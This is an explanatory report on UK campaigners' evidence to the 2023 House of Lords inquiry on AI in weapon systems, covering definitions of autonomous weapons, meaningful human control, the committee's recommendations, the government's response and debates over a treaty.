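# UNA-UK and UK campaigners' evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapon systems

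## UNA-UK, the UK campaign and the Lords inquiry

In 2023 a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, examined the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. Several people who gave evidence belonged to, or worked with, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the UK campaign"), a coalition that the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) coordinates. They wanted continued human control over the use of force, a treaty requiring it, and outside scrutiny of the Ministry of Defence (MoD). The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024.

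### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The exact wording is in dispute. On 27 April 2023, Lord Grocott, a member of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, complained of "this wretched business of definition" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

It is easier to agree on how these weapons work, which Elizabeth Minor (2023) explained in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*. Sensors gather information, and a computer calculates whether it matches a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon will treat as a target. If it matches, the weapon applies force. A person decides to use the weapon in an area, but nobody chooses the specific object it hits or when it fires. Richard Moyes, Minor's colleague, described the familiar case of missile defence in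 the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June. He said the system monitors an area of sky and responds when a radar signature fits its programmed profile.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 29 June, the software engineer Laura Nolan agreed with the chair that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous without any AI in it. The committee's inquiry covered AI anywhere in a weapon system, while the campaign is about weapons that choose their own targets, so the two subjects only partly overlap. The campaigners worry about AI mostly because it can produce target profiles that the weapon's user does not understand.

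International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Two of its duties recur throughout the debate. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. One of the main disagreements between the campaigners and the government is whether these general duties are enough for AWS. States have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty for banning or restricting inhumane weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

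Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. This check is called an Article 36 weapons review. Minor and Moyes work for a British non-profit, also called Article 36, that tries to reduce the harm weapons cause. The non-profit has no official part in the reviews, which governments carry out.

### UNA-UK and the coalition

UNA-UK is a British charity that campaigns for a stronger United Nations and has worked on autonomous weapons since 2013. It says it was a founding member of the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and that it hosts the coordinator of the UK chapter. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2025) said this hosting arrangement was still in place two years after the inquiry.

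The UK campaign is a network of British non-governmental organisations, technology experts and academics. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), a paper for the government's review of foreign and defence policy, names five steering members:

- Amnesty International UK
- Article 36
- Drone Wars UK, which researches armed drones and military AI
- UNA-UK
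- the UK section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF-UK)

UNA-UK submitted that paper on behalf of the whole coalition, noting that individual members might not endorse every point. Members gave evidence to the Lords inquiry separately and under their own names, so there too, one member's evidence may not reflect the views of the others.

In January 2022 five people, one from each steering member, signed a letter to the government. In it, Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) welcomed a "productive relationship" with officials and acknowledged "significant overlaps" in what the two sides wanted. Two of the signatories, Minor for Article 36 and Taniel Yusef for WILPF-UK, later gave evidence to the Lords.

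The coalition wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons, above all those that target people, and to regulate the rest. This is a less sweeping programme than its name suggests. At the June session, Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked Nolan and Yusef whether the campaign was "on a par with CND" (the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament) and wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons unilaterally. Both said no, and Lord Hamilton said he had thought the name "meant what it said on the tin".

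### How the inquiry came about

An earlier Lords committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, reported in 2018 on AI across the economy. It warned, Airforce Technology reported, that without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons the UK could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". The committee also said, according to UNA-UK, that the military use of AI merited a committee of its own, but neither House set one up for more than four years.

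The UK campaign spent part of that time cultivating parliamentarians. It ran an informal group with members from the four biggest parties and, according to UNA-UK's *Launched*, the notice announcing the group, offered them policy briefings, commentary on international meetings and invitations to events. UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* reports more than 20 parliamentary questions, ten oral interventions and three events over roughly two years. In November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones argued in a Lords debate for a legally binding instrument. Later that month Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have made the government review what AI weapons meant for British forces. He withdrew it, but the minister promised to talk to parliamentarians and civil society.

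Parliamentary activity increased in the second half of 2022. In August and September, peers tabled nine written questions on the government's new defence AI policy. On 7 September the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal cross-party body that Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired, held a hearing on autonomous weapons. The speakers included two campaign members, Yusef and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, who both later appeared before the Lords committee. In October the computer scientist Stuart Russell lectured to members of the Lords on the same subject. By then a one-year inquiry had been proposed, and the campaign said publicly that it hoped the House would accept the proposal.

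The Liaison Committee, which allocates committee resources in the Lords, made the decision. Its *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) describes the process. Members submitted 20 proposals by 9 September. The committee drew up a shortlist on 17 October, heard the lead proposers in person on 28 November, and published its choice of four on 7 December. It judged proposals on whether they made good use of members' expertise, complemented the work of Commons committees, crossed departmental boundaries and could be finished within a year. It chose AI in weapon systems, along with community health care, secondary education and horticulture.

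The House approved all four on 15 December. Hansard's *Thursday 15th December 2022* (2022) names Lord Clement-Jones as lead proposer of the weapons inquiry. The peers who spoke that day asked about devolution and the lack of a committee to review past legislation. Nobody objected to the weapons inquiry, and the House appointed its members on 31 January 2023.

It is hard to judge how much the campaign contributed to this. It had kept raising the subject with peers, and some of them used its analysis in debate. But the proposal came from the man who had chaired the 2018 committee, and he probably needed little persuading. UNA-UK itself credited "increasing parliamentary interest" and "a group of committed parliamentarians".

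### What the committee could and could not do

A special inquiry committee is a temporary body that examines one subject. According to Randalls Monitoring's *Lords Special Inquiry Committees* (2025), it usually consists of about 12 peers who work for around ten months and publish a report, and then it dissolves. It can invite written evidence, question witnesses in public, make visits and publish recommendations. The government normally responds within two months.

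The committee cannot oblige the government to accept its recommendations. It has also normally ceased to exist by the time the government responds, so it cannot summon a minister to defend the response. Any follow-up depends on individual peers, other committees and outside groups.

Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer with no party allegiance) and former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the committee. Two of its members, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Browne, had already argued the campaign's case in the chamber. Lord Hamilton's questions show that the campaigners could not count on the other members to agree.

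### The policy under examination

The committee was examining a policy less than a year old. In June 2022 the MoD had published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a 72-page plan for developing military AI with the private sector. An accompanying policy paper, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", explained how the ministry meant to earn trust for these systems. According to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*, the policy paper contained five ethical principles and announced an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of people from academia, industry, civil society and the ministry. Moyes was a member of that panel when he gave evidence.

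The key passage for the campaigners was an annex on lethal autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems* (2023) quotes the MoD as calling it unacceptable for a weapon to find, choose and strike its targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase refers to human control whose form varies with the weapon and the situation. In answer to one of the 2022 written questions, the government said that control need not mean a person watching in real time, and that operators could also exercise it by setting a system's parameters in advance.

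Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". They mean that people must understand a weapon's effects, and limit its use, well enough to make the decision to use force and to answer for it. How far this differs from the MoD's "context-appropriate human involvement" depends on the detail behind the MoD's phrase, and in 2022 there was little. The coalition first responded in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. It welcomed the government's acceptance that some line existed and its decision to drop an older definition that had covered only futuristic machines. But it said that the MoD's phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the ministry had drafted the policy without consulting the public.

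### Who gave evidence

The committee issued its call for evidence on 6 March 2023 and asked for replies by 10 April. It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article on the committee's report of the same name. Five of the 35 witnesses had ties to the UK campaign or its global parent. Two steering members, Article 36 and Drone Wars UK, also sent written evidence. Article 36 submitted its evidence through Minor, and Drone Wars UK submitted *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* through its researcher Peter Burt.

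Burt, Minor, Coyle and Moyes spoke for organisations. Coyle worked for Amnesty's international secretariat, whereas the steering member is Amnesty International UK, a separate part of the same movement. Noel Sharkey, Nolan and Yusef appeared as individual experts, and each told the committee about a connection with the campaign. Yusef is the least clear case, because the committee listed Yusef under a Cambridge research centre, but Yusef also held a post in the UK campaign and had left WILPF only a month earlier. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) had listed Yusef under the campaign itself for the September 2022 hearing.

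| Witness | Capacity | Connection with the campaign | Form and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Burt | For Drone Wars UK, as researcher | Steering member of the UK campaign | Written (AIW0008), April 2023 |
| Elizabeth Minor | For Article 36, as adviser | Steering member of the UK campaign | Written (AIW0017), April 2023 |
| Verity Coyle | For Amnesty International, as senior campaigner and adviser | Amnesty belongs to the global campaign; its UK section is a steering member of the UK campaign | Oral, 27 April 2023 |
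| Richard Moyes | For Article 36, as managing director | Steering member of the UK campaign; Moyes also coordinated the global campaign | Oral, 8 June 2023 |
| Noel Sharkey | Individual expert: emeritus professor of AI and robotics, University of Sheffield | Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the global campaign | Oral, 8 June 2023 |
| Laura Nolan | Individual expert: principal engineer, Stanza Systems | Had worked extensively with the campaign | Oral, 29 June 2023 |
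| Taniel Yusef | Individual expert: visiting researcher, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Technology developers' coordinator for the UK campaign; formerly at WILPF | Oral, 29 June 2023 |

No submission to the inquiry in UNA-UK's own name, or in the coalition's, has come to light.

UNA-UK commented on the inquiry from outside. In January 2023 it welcomed the new committee, predicted a "significant uptick in parliamentary scrutiny" and said it looked forward to contributing. It hoped the peers would examine the state of the technology, the adequacy of existing international law, Britain's part in negotiations towards a treaty and the quality of the MoD's strategy. It also wanted them to ask how far society should go in handing military operations to algorithms and sensors. UNA-UK's *Campaigning to stop killer robots* (2018) is a page of campaign news that it kept up to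 date. Items from the months of the inquiry include a report of 30 May about the committee's session on ethics and human rights and an open letter of 4 October calling on the government to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

The inquiry's later stages ran as follows:

- 7 September 2023: the committee questions the Minister for Defence Procurement. According to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, this was its only session with a member of the government.
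- 1 December 2023: the committee publishes *Proceed with Caution*, with 36 conclusions and recommendations.
- 21 February 2024: the UK government's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024) appears, almost three weeks past the usual two months.
- 19 April 2024: the Lords debate the report. Hansard's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) has Lord Lisvane opening for the committee and calling AI in weapons "a fast-moving subject".

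## Human control and weapons that target people

### The argument for meaningful human control

The campaigners' case starts from the premise that the user of an AWS cannot be sure what it will hit, because a sensor reading determines exactly where and when it applies force. Minor pointed out that a target profile will also match things nobody meant to hit, because it only approximates a human idea such as "tank".

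How much the user knows therefore depends on how widely and how long the weapon can search. Someone who has just surveyed a small, empty valley can predict fairly well what a weapon will find there in the next ten minutes, but nobody can do that for a whole province over a week. Complex target profiles also make prediction harder.

Minor argued that the judgements about civilian harm that IHL requires weaken when they rest on "more and more diluted understandings" of what the weapon will strike. The law sets no maximum area or duration for a single attack, so a military could apply one legal judgement to a very long search. Accountability also weakens, because it is hard to blame a commander for a strike they could not have foreseen, and nobody can hold a machine responsible.

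All of this holds even if the machines are accurate. A weapon could recognise tanks perfectly, and its user could still not know that one was parked beside a school.

### Article 36's questions to the government

Minor takes meaningful human control to mean that users know what the weapon might hit, whether by mistake or on purpose, and limit where and for how long it operates enough to apply the law. To find out where the government stood, Minor repeated a set of questions that Moyes had published in 2019 and that Article 36 had already put to ministers.

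Seven of them concern how people use a weapon. Article 36 asked whether the government agreed that users should:

- take full responsibility for checking the risk to civilians
- avoid places where military targets mix with civilian objects that the weapon would also attack
- limit the area
- limit the duration
- make the legal judgement close enough to the strike for it still to be relevant
- set the number of strikes
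- understand the type of force the weapon will apply

A hypothetical drone illustrates why these standards matter. It carries six small missiles and fires at any hot metal object between five and nine metres long. A commander sends it over four square kilometres of desert for 30 minutes and allows one strike. Surveillance from the past hour shows an armoured column and no civilian traffic, and the commander knows the missile's blast radius. This use meets all seven standards.

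The next day the commander sends the same drone over 400 square kilometres, including a market town, for 24 hours, and lets it fire all six missiles. The commander has now lost most of the control over it, because it covers a hundred times the area for 48 times as long. Buses and grain lorries match the target profile as well as armoured vehicles do, and by evening the commander's legal judgement is many hours old.

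The other five questions are about the weapon itself. Article 36 asked whether the government would accept each of the following. The examples adapt the imagined drone:

- **Identifying people by biometrics.** The drone searches for human faces or a human way of walking.
- **Selecting groups by perceived race, gender or age.** It fires at anyone who looks like a man of military age.
- **Changing the target's characteristics after activation, without a person's approval.** It detects pick-up trucks travelling with the armoured column and adds them to its profile.
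- **Using a profile whose physical features the user does not know.** The manufacturer replaces the heat-and-size rule with a neural network trained on pictures of tanks. The commander knows what the drone is for, but not which features will make it fire.
- **Using a weapon without knowing what else it might hit.** Nobody has told the commander about the grain lorries.

Article 36 wanted a treaty to ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons that users cannot adequately understand or limit. The other campaigners agreed on the first group but defined the second differently. Burt wanted to ban any weapon whose target profile came from machine learning. In April, Verity Coyle gave the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee a narrower example, systems that use machine learning to change their own critical settings. A drone with a neural network that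 stays fixed after training would fall under Burt's ban but not clearly under Coyle's. Under Article 36's proposal, it would depend on how well the user understood the drone. The difference is important because much image-recognition software also stays fixed after training.

### The evidence from air defence

Burt also cited five failures of highly automated air defence systems already in service. In three, the systems shot down airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020. In the other two, during the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot systems attacked friendly aircraft. Burt blamed the speed of these systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands they place on operators. He argued that operators went from "active controllers to passive supervisors" as computers took over more of the work.

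But Burt acknowledged that all five systems had human operators at least nominally in command, so the cases cannot show what happens when nobody approves a strike. They better support the narrower claim that a person at the controls may have little real control when there are only seconds to decide and the computer supplies most of the information.

The evidence is limited even for that claim. Burt gave the same three causes for all five incidents, without separating the machines' errors from the crews'. He also gave no figures for how often such systems work correctly. A supporter of automation could read the same incidents as human error under pressure.

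Laura Nolan told the committee in June that people are "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", especially when the machine is usually right, because watching it is so boring. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The week before, Nolan had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a bad change that ChatGPT suggested. She welcomed the MoD's aim of reducing automation bias, but thought that eliminating it was "probably a pipe dream".

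Her other concern was that a commander cannot foresee every outcome, because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when many components interact. She retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about a pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile in an exercise. The aircraft's software detected that the firing tube was blocked and switched to another, which held a live missile. The software worked as designed, but it did not detect that this was an exercise.

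Lord Houghton of Richmond, a committee member and former professional soldier, objected that ships already delegate their self-defence to automated weapons, because people react too slowly. He thought better technology might gradually make it safe to delegate more. Taniel Yusef replied that such weapons respond to a particular ballistic signature and do not have to judge collateral damage. Nolan added that missile defence crews usually work beside the weapon and "can look out the window", whereas nobody is beside a weapon that roams in search of targets. If operators struggle even with a good view, as Burt's cases suggest, roaming weapons should be harder to control. But the two kinds of system differ so much that neither the failures nor the successes of air defence prove much about roaming weapons.

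### Why the campaigners single out people as targets

Coyle argued that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions threatens human dignity. She cited the Martens clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific treaty rule covers them. Minor called the problem "digital dehumanisation" because the weapon processes a person as an object. Both also warned that a weapon could reproduce discrimination in its data, or kill people based on encoded indicators of race or gender.

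Yusef added practical objections. People are harder for sensors to recognise than "a big piece of metal" because they move and vary in shape, and even airport scanners have difficulty recognising them. A person's legal status can also change instantly, for example when a soldier surrenders.

The committee's questions about Phalanx, an automated gun that defends Royal Navy ships against missiles and aircraft, exposed a problem with the proposed ban. Lord Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap the gun. When she said the ban concerned human targets, he pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a human in it. The chair concluded that she would ban Phalanx, and Coyle replied, "If it is targeting humans, yes." Later in the session she said that she had misspoken. She would regulate Phalanx rather than ban it, because it operates within a set time and space, can be switched off and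 does not learn.

Minor's wording avoids this problem. The aircraft, not the pilot's body, sets off Phalanx, so the weapon falls outside the ban even if it kills the pilot. But this makes the moral line look less clear. A weapon that detects lorries could lawfully kill 20 soldiers inside one, while a sentry gun that detects people could not lawfully kill a single soldier on foot. The practical argument justifies this difference better than the argument from dignity does, because lorries are easier to recognise than combatants, whereas the soldiers in the lorry also die without anyone choosing them individually.

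### Could machines do better than people?

Other witnesses thought autonomous weapons might eventually save lives. On 20 April, Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer working at Fujitsu, proposed to the committee that the armed forces measure how often people make mistakes in a given scenario, then put machines through the same scenario. He argued that refusing to delegate to the machines would be unethical if they attacked the wrong thing less often and missed fewer real targets. He suggested that a bereaved parent might one day sue the MoD for leaving the decision to a human.

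General Sir Chris Deverell, a former commander of Joint Forces Command, told the committee that IHL "absolutely" requires human control today, because machines may make mistakes. Unlike the campaigners, he saw no reason in principle why a machine should never make the decision. He complained that people compare new technology with perfection instead of with how humans perform in the confusion of war, and suggested that AI might in time discriminate between targets better than people do.

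Lord Browne asked whether engineers could train an algorithm to make proportionality decisions. Nolan said no, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the wider strategy, which the commander knows but the weapon has no information about. Yusef also said no, because nobody can know how an AI weapon will reach its goal until it has done so.

Yusef explained that image-recognition software assigns pixels to whichever category scores highest, so it can label a cat as a dog. When Lord Sarfraz remarked that he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself, Yusef replied, "I assume you did not shoot it." Yusef feared that after a strike on civilians, the weapon's record might still show a military base "because the coded maths says so".

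Lord Sarfraz had a point, because showing that machines make mistakes does not show that they make more than people. Nolan's answer is stronger, because better image recognition would not enable a weapon to assess a target's value to the campaign. Dear's test also has a practical problem. Nolan told the committee that large combat datasets hardly exist, so a weapon that does well in a simulator may do worse in a real war.

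Still, Dear raised the difficulty that if a weapon that targets people killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Neither Minor nor Coyle told the committee how they would weigh dignity against those deaths. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, noted that IHL also contains this tension, between every person's right to life and the need to weigh numbers of deaths. He saw no straightforward way to code it into a machine.

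### What the committee recommended and how the government replied

The committee agreed with the campaigners on the main principle. *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the committee's report, lists human control at every stage as one of four headline proposals. In the Lords debate the following April, Lord Houghton called the need to preserve human agency "perhaps the single most important element" of the committee's findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

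The relevant conclusions and recommendations are numbers 10–12 and 20–24. The UK Government answered them in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

| Subject | What the committee concluded or recommended | What the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| Human control (10, 11) | Control is hard to define and depends on the system, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long people use it. The government must build it into every stage, especially selecting and attacking targets. | It is committed to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The type and timing will vary. |
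| Training (12) | Operators need enough technical knowledge to override the system when necessary. | It agrees, though operators need not know as much as engineers. It is exploring a specialist trade for AI operators, with licences and regular recertification. |
| Compliance with IHL (20, 21) | The government must demonstrate that its AI-enabled AWS have enough human control to comply. | It agrees that weapons must comply. Controls apply before use (testing, training), during it (setting parameters, monitoring) and afterwards (investigations). |
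| Weapons reviews (22) | The government must show Parliament that its reviews work for AI-enabled AWS, particularly those that keep learning, and set thresholds for a new review. | Reviews are iterative. A new one "would be appropriate" if an update materially changes the weapon. The process will need to adapt to systems that learn. |
| Accountability (23, 24) | Accountability cannot pass to machines. The government must commit to meaningful human control in all AI-enabled AWS that it deploys. | It "entirely" agrees on accountability, which it assigns through the chain of command, rules of engagement and safety duties. |

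The committee adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" and recognised that this control is affected by where and for how long a weapon operates. But it proposed no limits on location or duration, and no specific ban on weapons that target people or on target profiles that users cannot understand. Several of its recommendations covered only AI-enabled weapons, whereas the campaigners wanted rules for any weapon that uses sensors to choose its targets.

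The disagreement over wording narrowed when the government accepted the phrase "meaningful human control". Coyle had objected to "involvement" because it is weaker than "control", while Minor had thought the two phrases could mean much the same. It remained unclear how much control the government would require.

Its one example was that a high-speed air defence system, or an engagement at sea, might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would. The campaigners reason in much the same way, since users can predict far more about an empty sky than about a crowded city. But the example does not establish how much autonomy is too much in a city, or whether some weapons should never operate there.

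The defence procurement minister, James Cartlidge, had been more specific when he appeared before the committee in September 2023. He used Phalanx to explain context-appropriate human involvement, saying that the commanding officer has to judge that the situation warrants switching it on. If the gun could switch itself on and engage, he said, it would be fully autonomous. This is a very low standard. On the campaigners' definition, a person activates every AWS, so even the imagined drone over the market town would meet it. The government's 2024 reply added parameters, monitoring and training, but still set no minimum level of human involvement.

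The government's reply on weapons reviews was similarly open-ended. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute had told the committee in April that the US Department of Defense required a new review after a "substantial" change without explaining what counted as substantial. The British government's term, "material" change, is similarly unclear. Yusef worried that a weapon that updates itself in the field eventually stops being the one the reviewers approved. The government acknowledged the difficulty but did not set the thresholds the committee had asked for.

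The government's replies to these recommendations did not directly answer any of Article 36's five questions about kinds of weapon. The government promised that commanders and operators would understand a system's "capabilities and limitations", which may or may not include the features that make it fire and the other objects it could hit. It did not say whether a weapon may change its own target characteristics after activation, and it did not mention biometric targeting or selecting people by race, gender or age.

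It came closer on the seven questions about use. It agreed that people remain responsible and listed setting a system's parameters among its controls. But it did not commit to limiting the area, duration or number of strikes, or to keeping the legal judgement close in time to the attack. Nor did it rule out using a weapon where the civilian and military objects it would attack are mixed together.

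The committee is partly responsible for the government's silence about targeting people, because it made no recommendation on the subject for the government to answer. Members of the UK campaign had criticised the same omission in June 2022, in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. Twenty months later, they still did not know whether the government thought it acceptable for a machine to identify people and fire on them automatically.

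## A definition and a treaty

The campaigners wanted Britain to support a treaty on AWS, which raised the question of what a treaty would cover. The committee asked the government to adopt a definition. The government refused, partly because it thought a definition would help the people who wanted a treaty.

### Competing definitions

Minor defined AWS by their sensors, which "determine where and when force will occur". This definition covers both a ship's anti-missile gun and a drone that hunts for tanks. Minor objected to the word "lethal" in the CCW's term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Any weapon can kill, so the word does not describe how a particular kind of weapon works.

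Moyes gave the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee much the same definition in June, and said it followed that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of IHL. Noel Sharkey, who appeared beside him, preferred a one-line American definition: a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further human supervision. He said the key factor was "this delegation of the decision to kill".

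Despite their similar-sounding definitions, the two witnesses classified existing weapons differently. Moyes counted missile defence as autonomous and acceptable, because its users control it effectively. Sharkey put Phalanx and the Iron Dome missile defence system in a separate class, "weapons that sense and react to military objects". His example of a weapon that could go beyond that class was the MANTIS NB, a German gun that shoots down mortar shells. He said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, the system could also locate the mortar. If it then fired there automatically, nobody would have checked whether the mortar was in the middle of a village.

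Lord Grocott asked the campaigners to name an existing piece of equipment they would ban. Moyes was not sure that any current weapon was straightforwardly impossible to control. He placed the HAROP, a munition that circles over an area looking for targets, "on the boundaries" of what was acceptable. He also mentioned sentry guns on the Korean border that can target people automatically, although their operators do not use them that way. He would ban using them to target people automatically, and told Lord Hamilton that he would still do so if North Korea built an identical gun.

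The campaign was mostly asking for law against weapons that did not exist yet, or that nobody was using in the way it objected to. This made it harder for peers to picture the problem. Moyes thought it was the right time to act, because it is easier to set limits on a weapon before armed forces have invested in it than to make them give it up.

### The definition the government declined

The committee concluded that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to make policy on AWS and take a full part in international talks. In recommendation 5 it proposed two definitions, which the UK Government reprinted in its reply:

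- **Fully autonomous** systems, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" and need no further intervention by an operator.
- **Partially autonomous** systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying or engaging a target.

The government already knew the first of these. In March 2023 Britain had co-sponsored draft articles on AWS at the CCW with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Minor quoted the articles' definition in April, and the committee's wording is identical from "once activated" onwards. The committee mainly added the label "fully". Minor thought the definition, apart from the word "lethal", broadly covered the weapons that needed regulating.

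The UK Government nevertheless said it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". It worried mainly that people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" at the worst possible time, given Russia's action in Ukraine, though it accepted that the committee did not intend such a ban. It also feared that adversaries would use legal pressure to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves.

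Its more technical objection was that the definition describes what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban based on the definition could therefore cover weapons that can act autonomously but whose operators never let them, such as the Korean sentry guns.

This is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted ban, but a definition does not have to lead to one. The draft articles used the same definition but prohibited only weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. It is also unclear how much the refusal protected Britain, since campaigners could already point to the wording it had co-sponsored.

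The United Kingdom's 2024 submission, *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, gave the government's own description of "fully autonomous" weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It stated that Britain had none and did not intend to develop any. It also argued that nobody can remove human responsibility, however autonomous a weapon is. If so, no weapon could fit the second part of the description. The first part depends on "context-appropriate human involvement", for which the government had set no minimum.

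Phalanx shows how much the choice of definition matters:

| Definition | Is Phalanx autonomous once someone has switched it on? |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, because its sensors determine when and where it fires. |
| Sharkey | No, because it only reacts to military objects. |
| The committee, "fully" | Yes, if shooting at a missile counts as lethal force. |
| The committee, "partially" | Yes, even if it does not count as "fully" autonomous. |
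| The government's 2024 description of "fully" autonomous | No, because a commander decides to switch it on and answers for its use. |

Under the committee's definition, the government might have had to admit that it already owned a fully autonomous weapon. This would have been awkward after years of denials, though the government did not give it as a reason for refusing the definition.

### What a treaty would add

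The campaigners argued that IHL leaves gaps because its drafters assumed that people would make the decisions. Sharkey told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the law's last major update was in 1977, when small personal computers were just appearing. The text does not explicitly require a human to control an attack.

Moyes wanted to turn the two parts of meaningful human control, understanding a weapon and limiting its use, into legal duties. The Bishop of Coventry asked whether this amounted to a new layer of interpretation rather than a major change in the law. Moyes largely agreed but still wanted the duties in an international legal instrument. He said the ban on targeting people was different because it was a precaution that went beyond interpreting existing rules.

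He also thought the gaps weakened national weapons reviews. If the law has no test for how well a user must understand a weapon, the reviewers have none either. Because states often keep their reviews secret, shared standards do not develop.

The ICRC's Alexi Drew made a more modest case at a parliamentary roundtable in February 2025. According to the Parliamentary Human Rights Group's *Panel Event in support of UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Drew saw no gap in the law as such, but wanted a treaty to counter permissive interpretations of it. UNA-UK had similarly said that the government ignored how differently states interpret IHL. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that IHL does not cover AWS at all. It is also closer to the government's position, since both sides accept that the law applies but disagree about whether states need to spell out how.

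### The government's case against new law

The UK Government told the committee that IHL was an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". On this view, a treaty would add little because anyone who uses an AWS indiscriminately already breaks the law. In its 2024 submission, the United Kingdom also argued that autonomy could improve compliance, because better and faster analysis might protect civilians.

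The United Kingdom also doubted that a treaty could keep up with technology. *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, its statement to the CCW, argued that fast-developing technologies need rules tailored to each technology and use. It preferred to collect good practice. Moyes answered, in evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, that a treaty should avoid mentioning particular forms of AI. A rule that users must understand what will make a weapon fire would still apply if engineers replaced neural networks with something else.

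The hardest question is whether a treaty would restrain the states that worry Britain most. The British government wanted any rules to bind all the countries likely to build AWS, so it called the CCW's consensus rule "crucial". Yet it expected some of those countries to act in bad faith. A government that wants to build unsafe weapons can use the consensus rule to block strict limits, or agree to limits and then break them. The British position therefore protected the country from one-sided restrictions but offered no obvious way to restrain its adversaries.

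In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) argued that willing states should go ahead with a treaty because it could still influence the decisions of states that didn't join, and because without one the practice of the most aggressive users would set the standard. At the 2025 roundtable, Minor pointed out that the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had helped civilians even though some states never joined.

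The comparison is limited because a government that thinks autonomous weapons will decide its next war has more reason to stay outside a treaty than one that merely finds mines useful. Minor's examples show that a partial treaty can reduce harm, but not that it would make Russia hold back in a war with a country that had signed.

### Deadlock in Geneva

The campaigners also disagreed with the government about where to negotiate. Minor predicted in April 2023 that the CCW would produce no legally or politically binding rules, because Russia was blocking progress and other states developing AWS would do the same. The UN General Assembly includes every state and can decide by majority vote.

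Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who researched AWS at the University of Buckingham, agreed. He complained to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that Russia was deciding the agenda's ambition, scope and pace. Sharkey said he often saw British diplomats "huddled in a corner" with the Americans. Moyes was more generous because he thought he was not "a million miles away" from British officials on the substance, and he blamed a lack of political leadership.

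The coalition sent the committee its own written evidence, but only one line of it has been found. Article 36 quoted the UK campaign as asking the government to take part in "any and all international processes and fora" on regulating AWS.

### What the committee meant by an "instrument"

In Recommendation 25, the committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal AWS". It wanted states to agree on what makes a system compliant with international humanitarian law, said that "non-compliant systems should be prohibited", and asked the government to lead. Drone Wars UK described this as an "unequivocal position in support of an international treaty".

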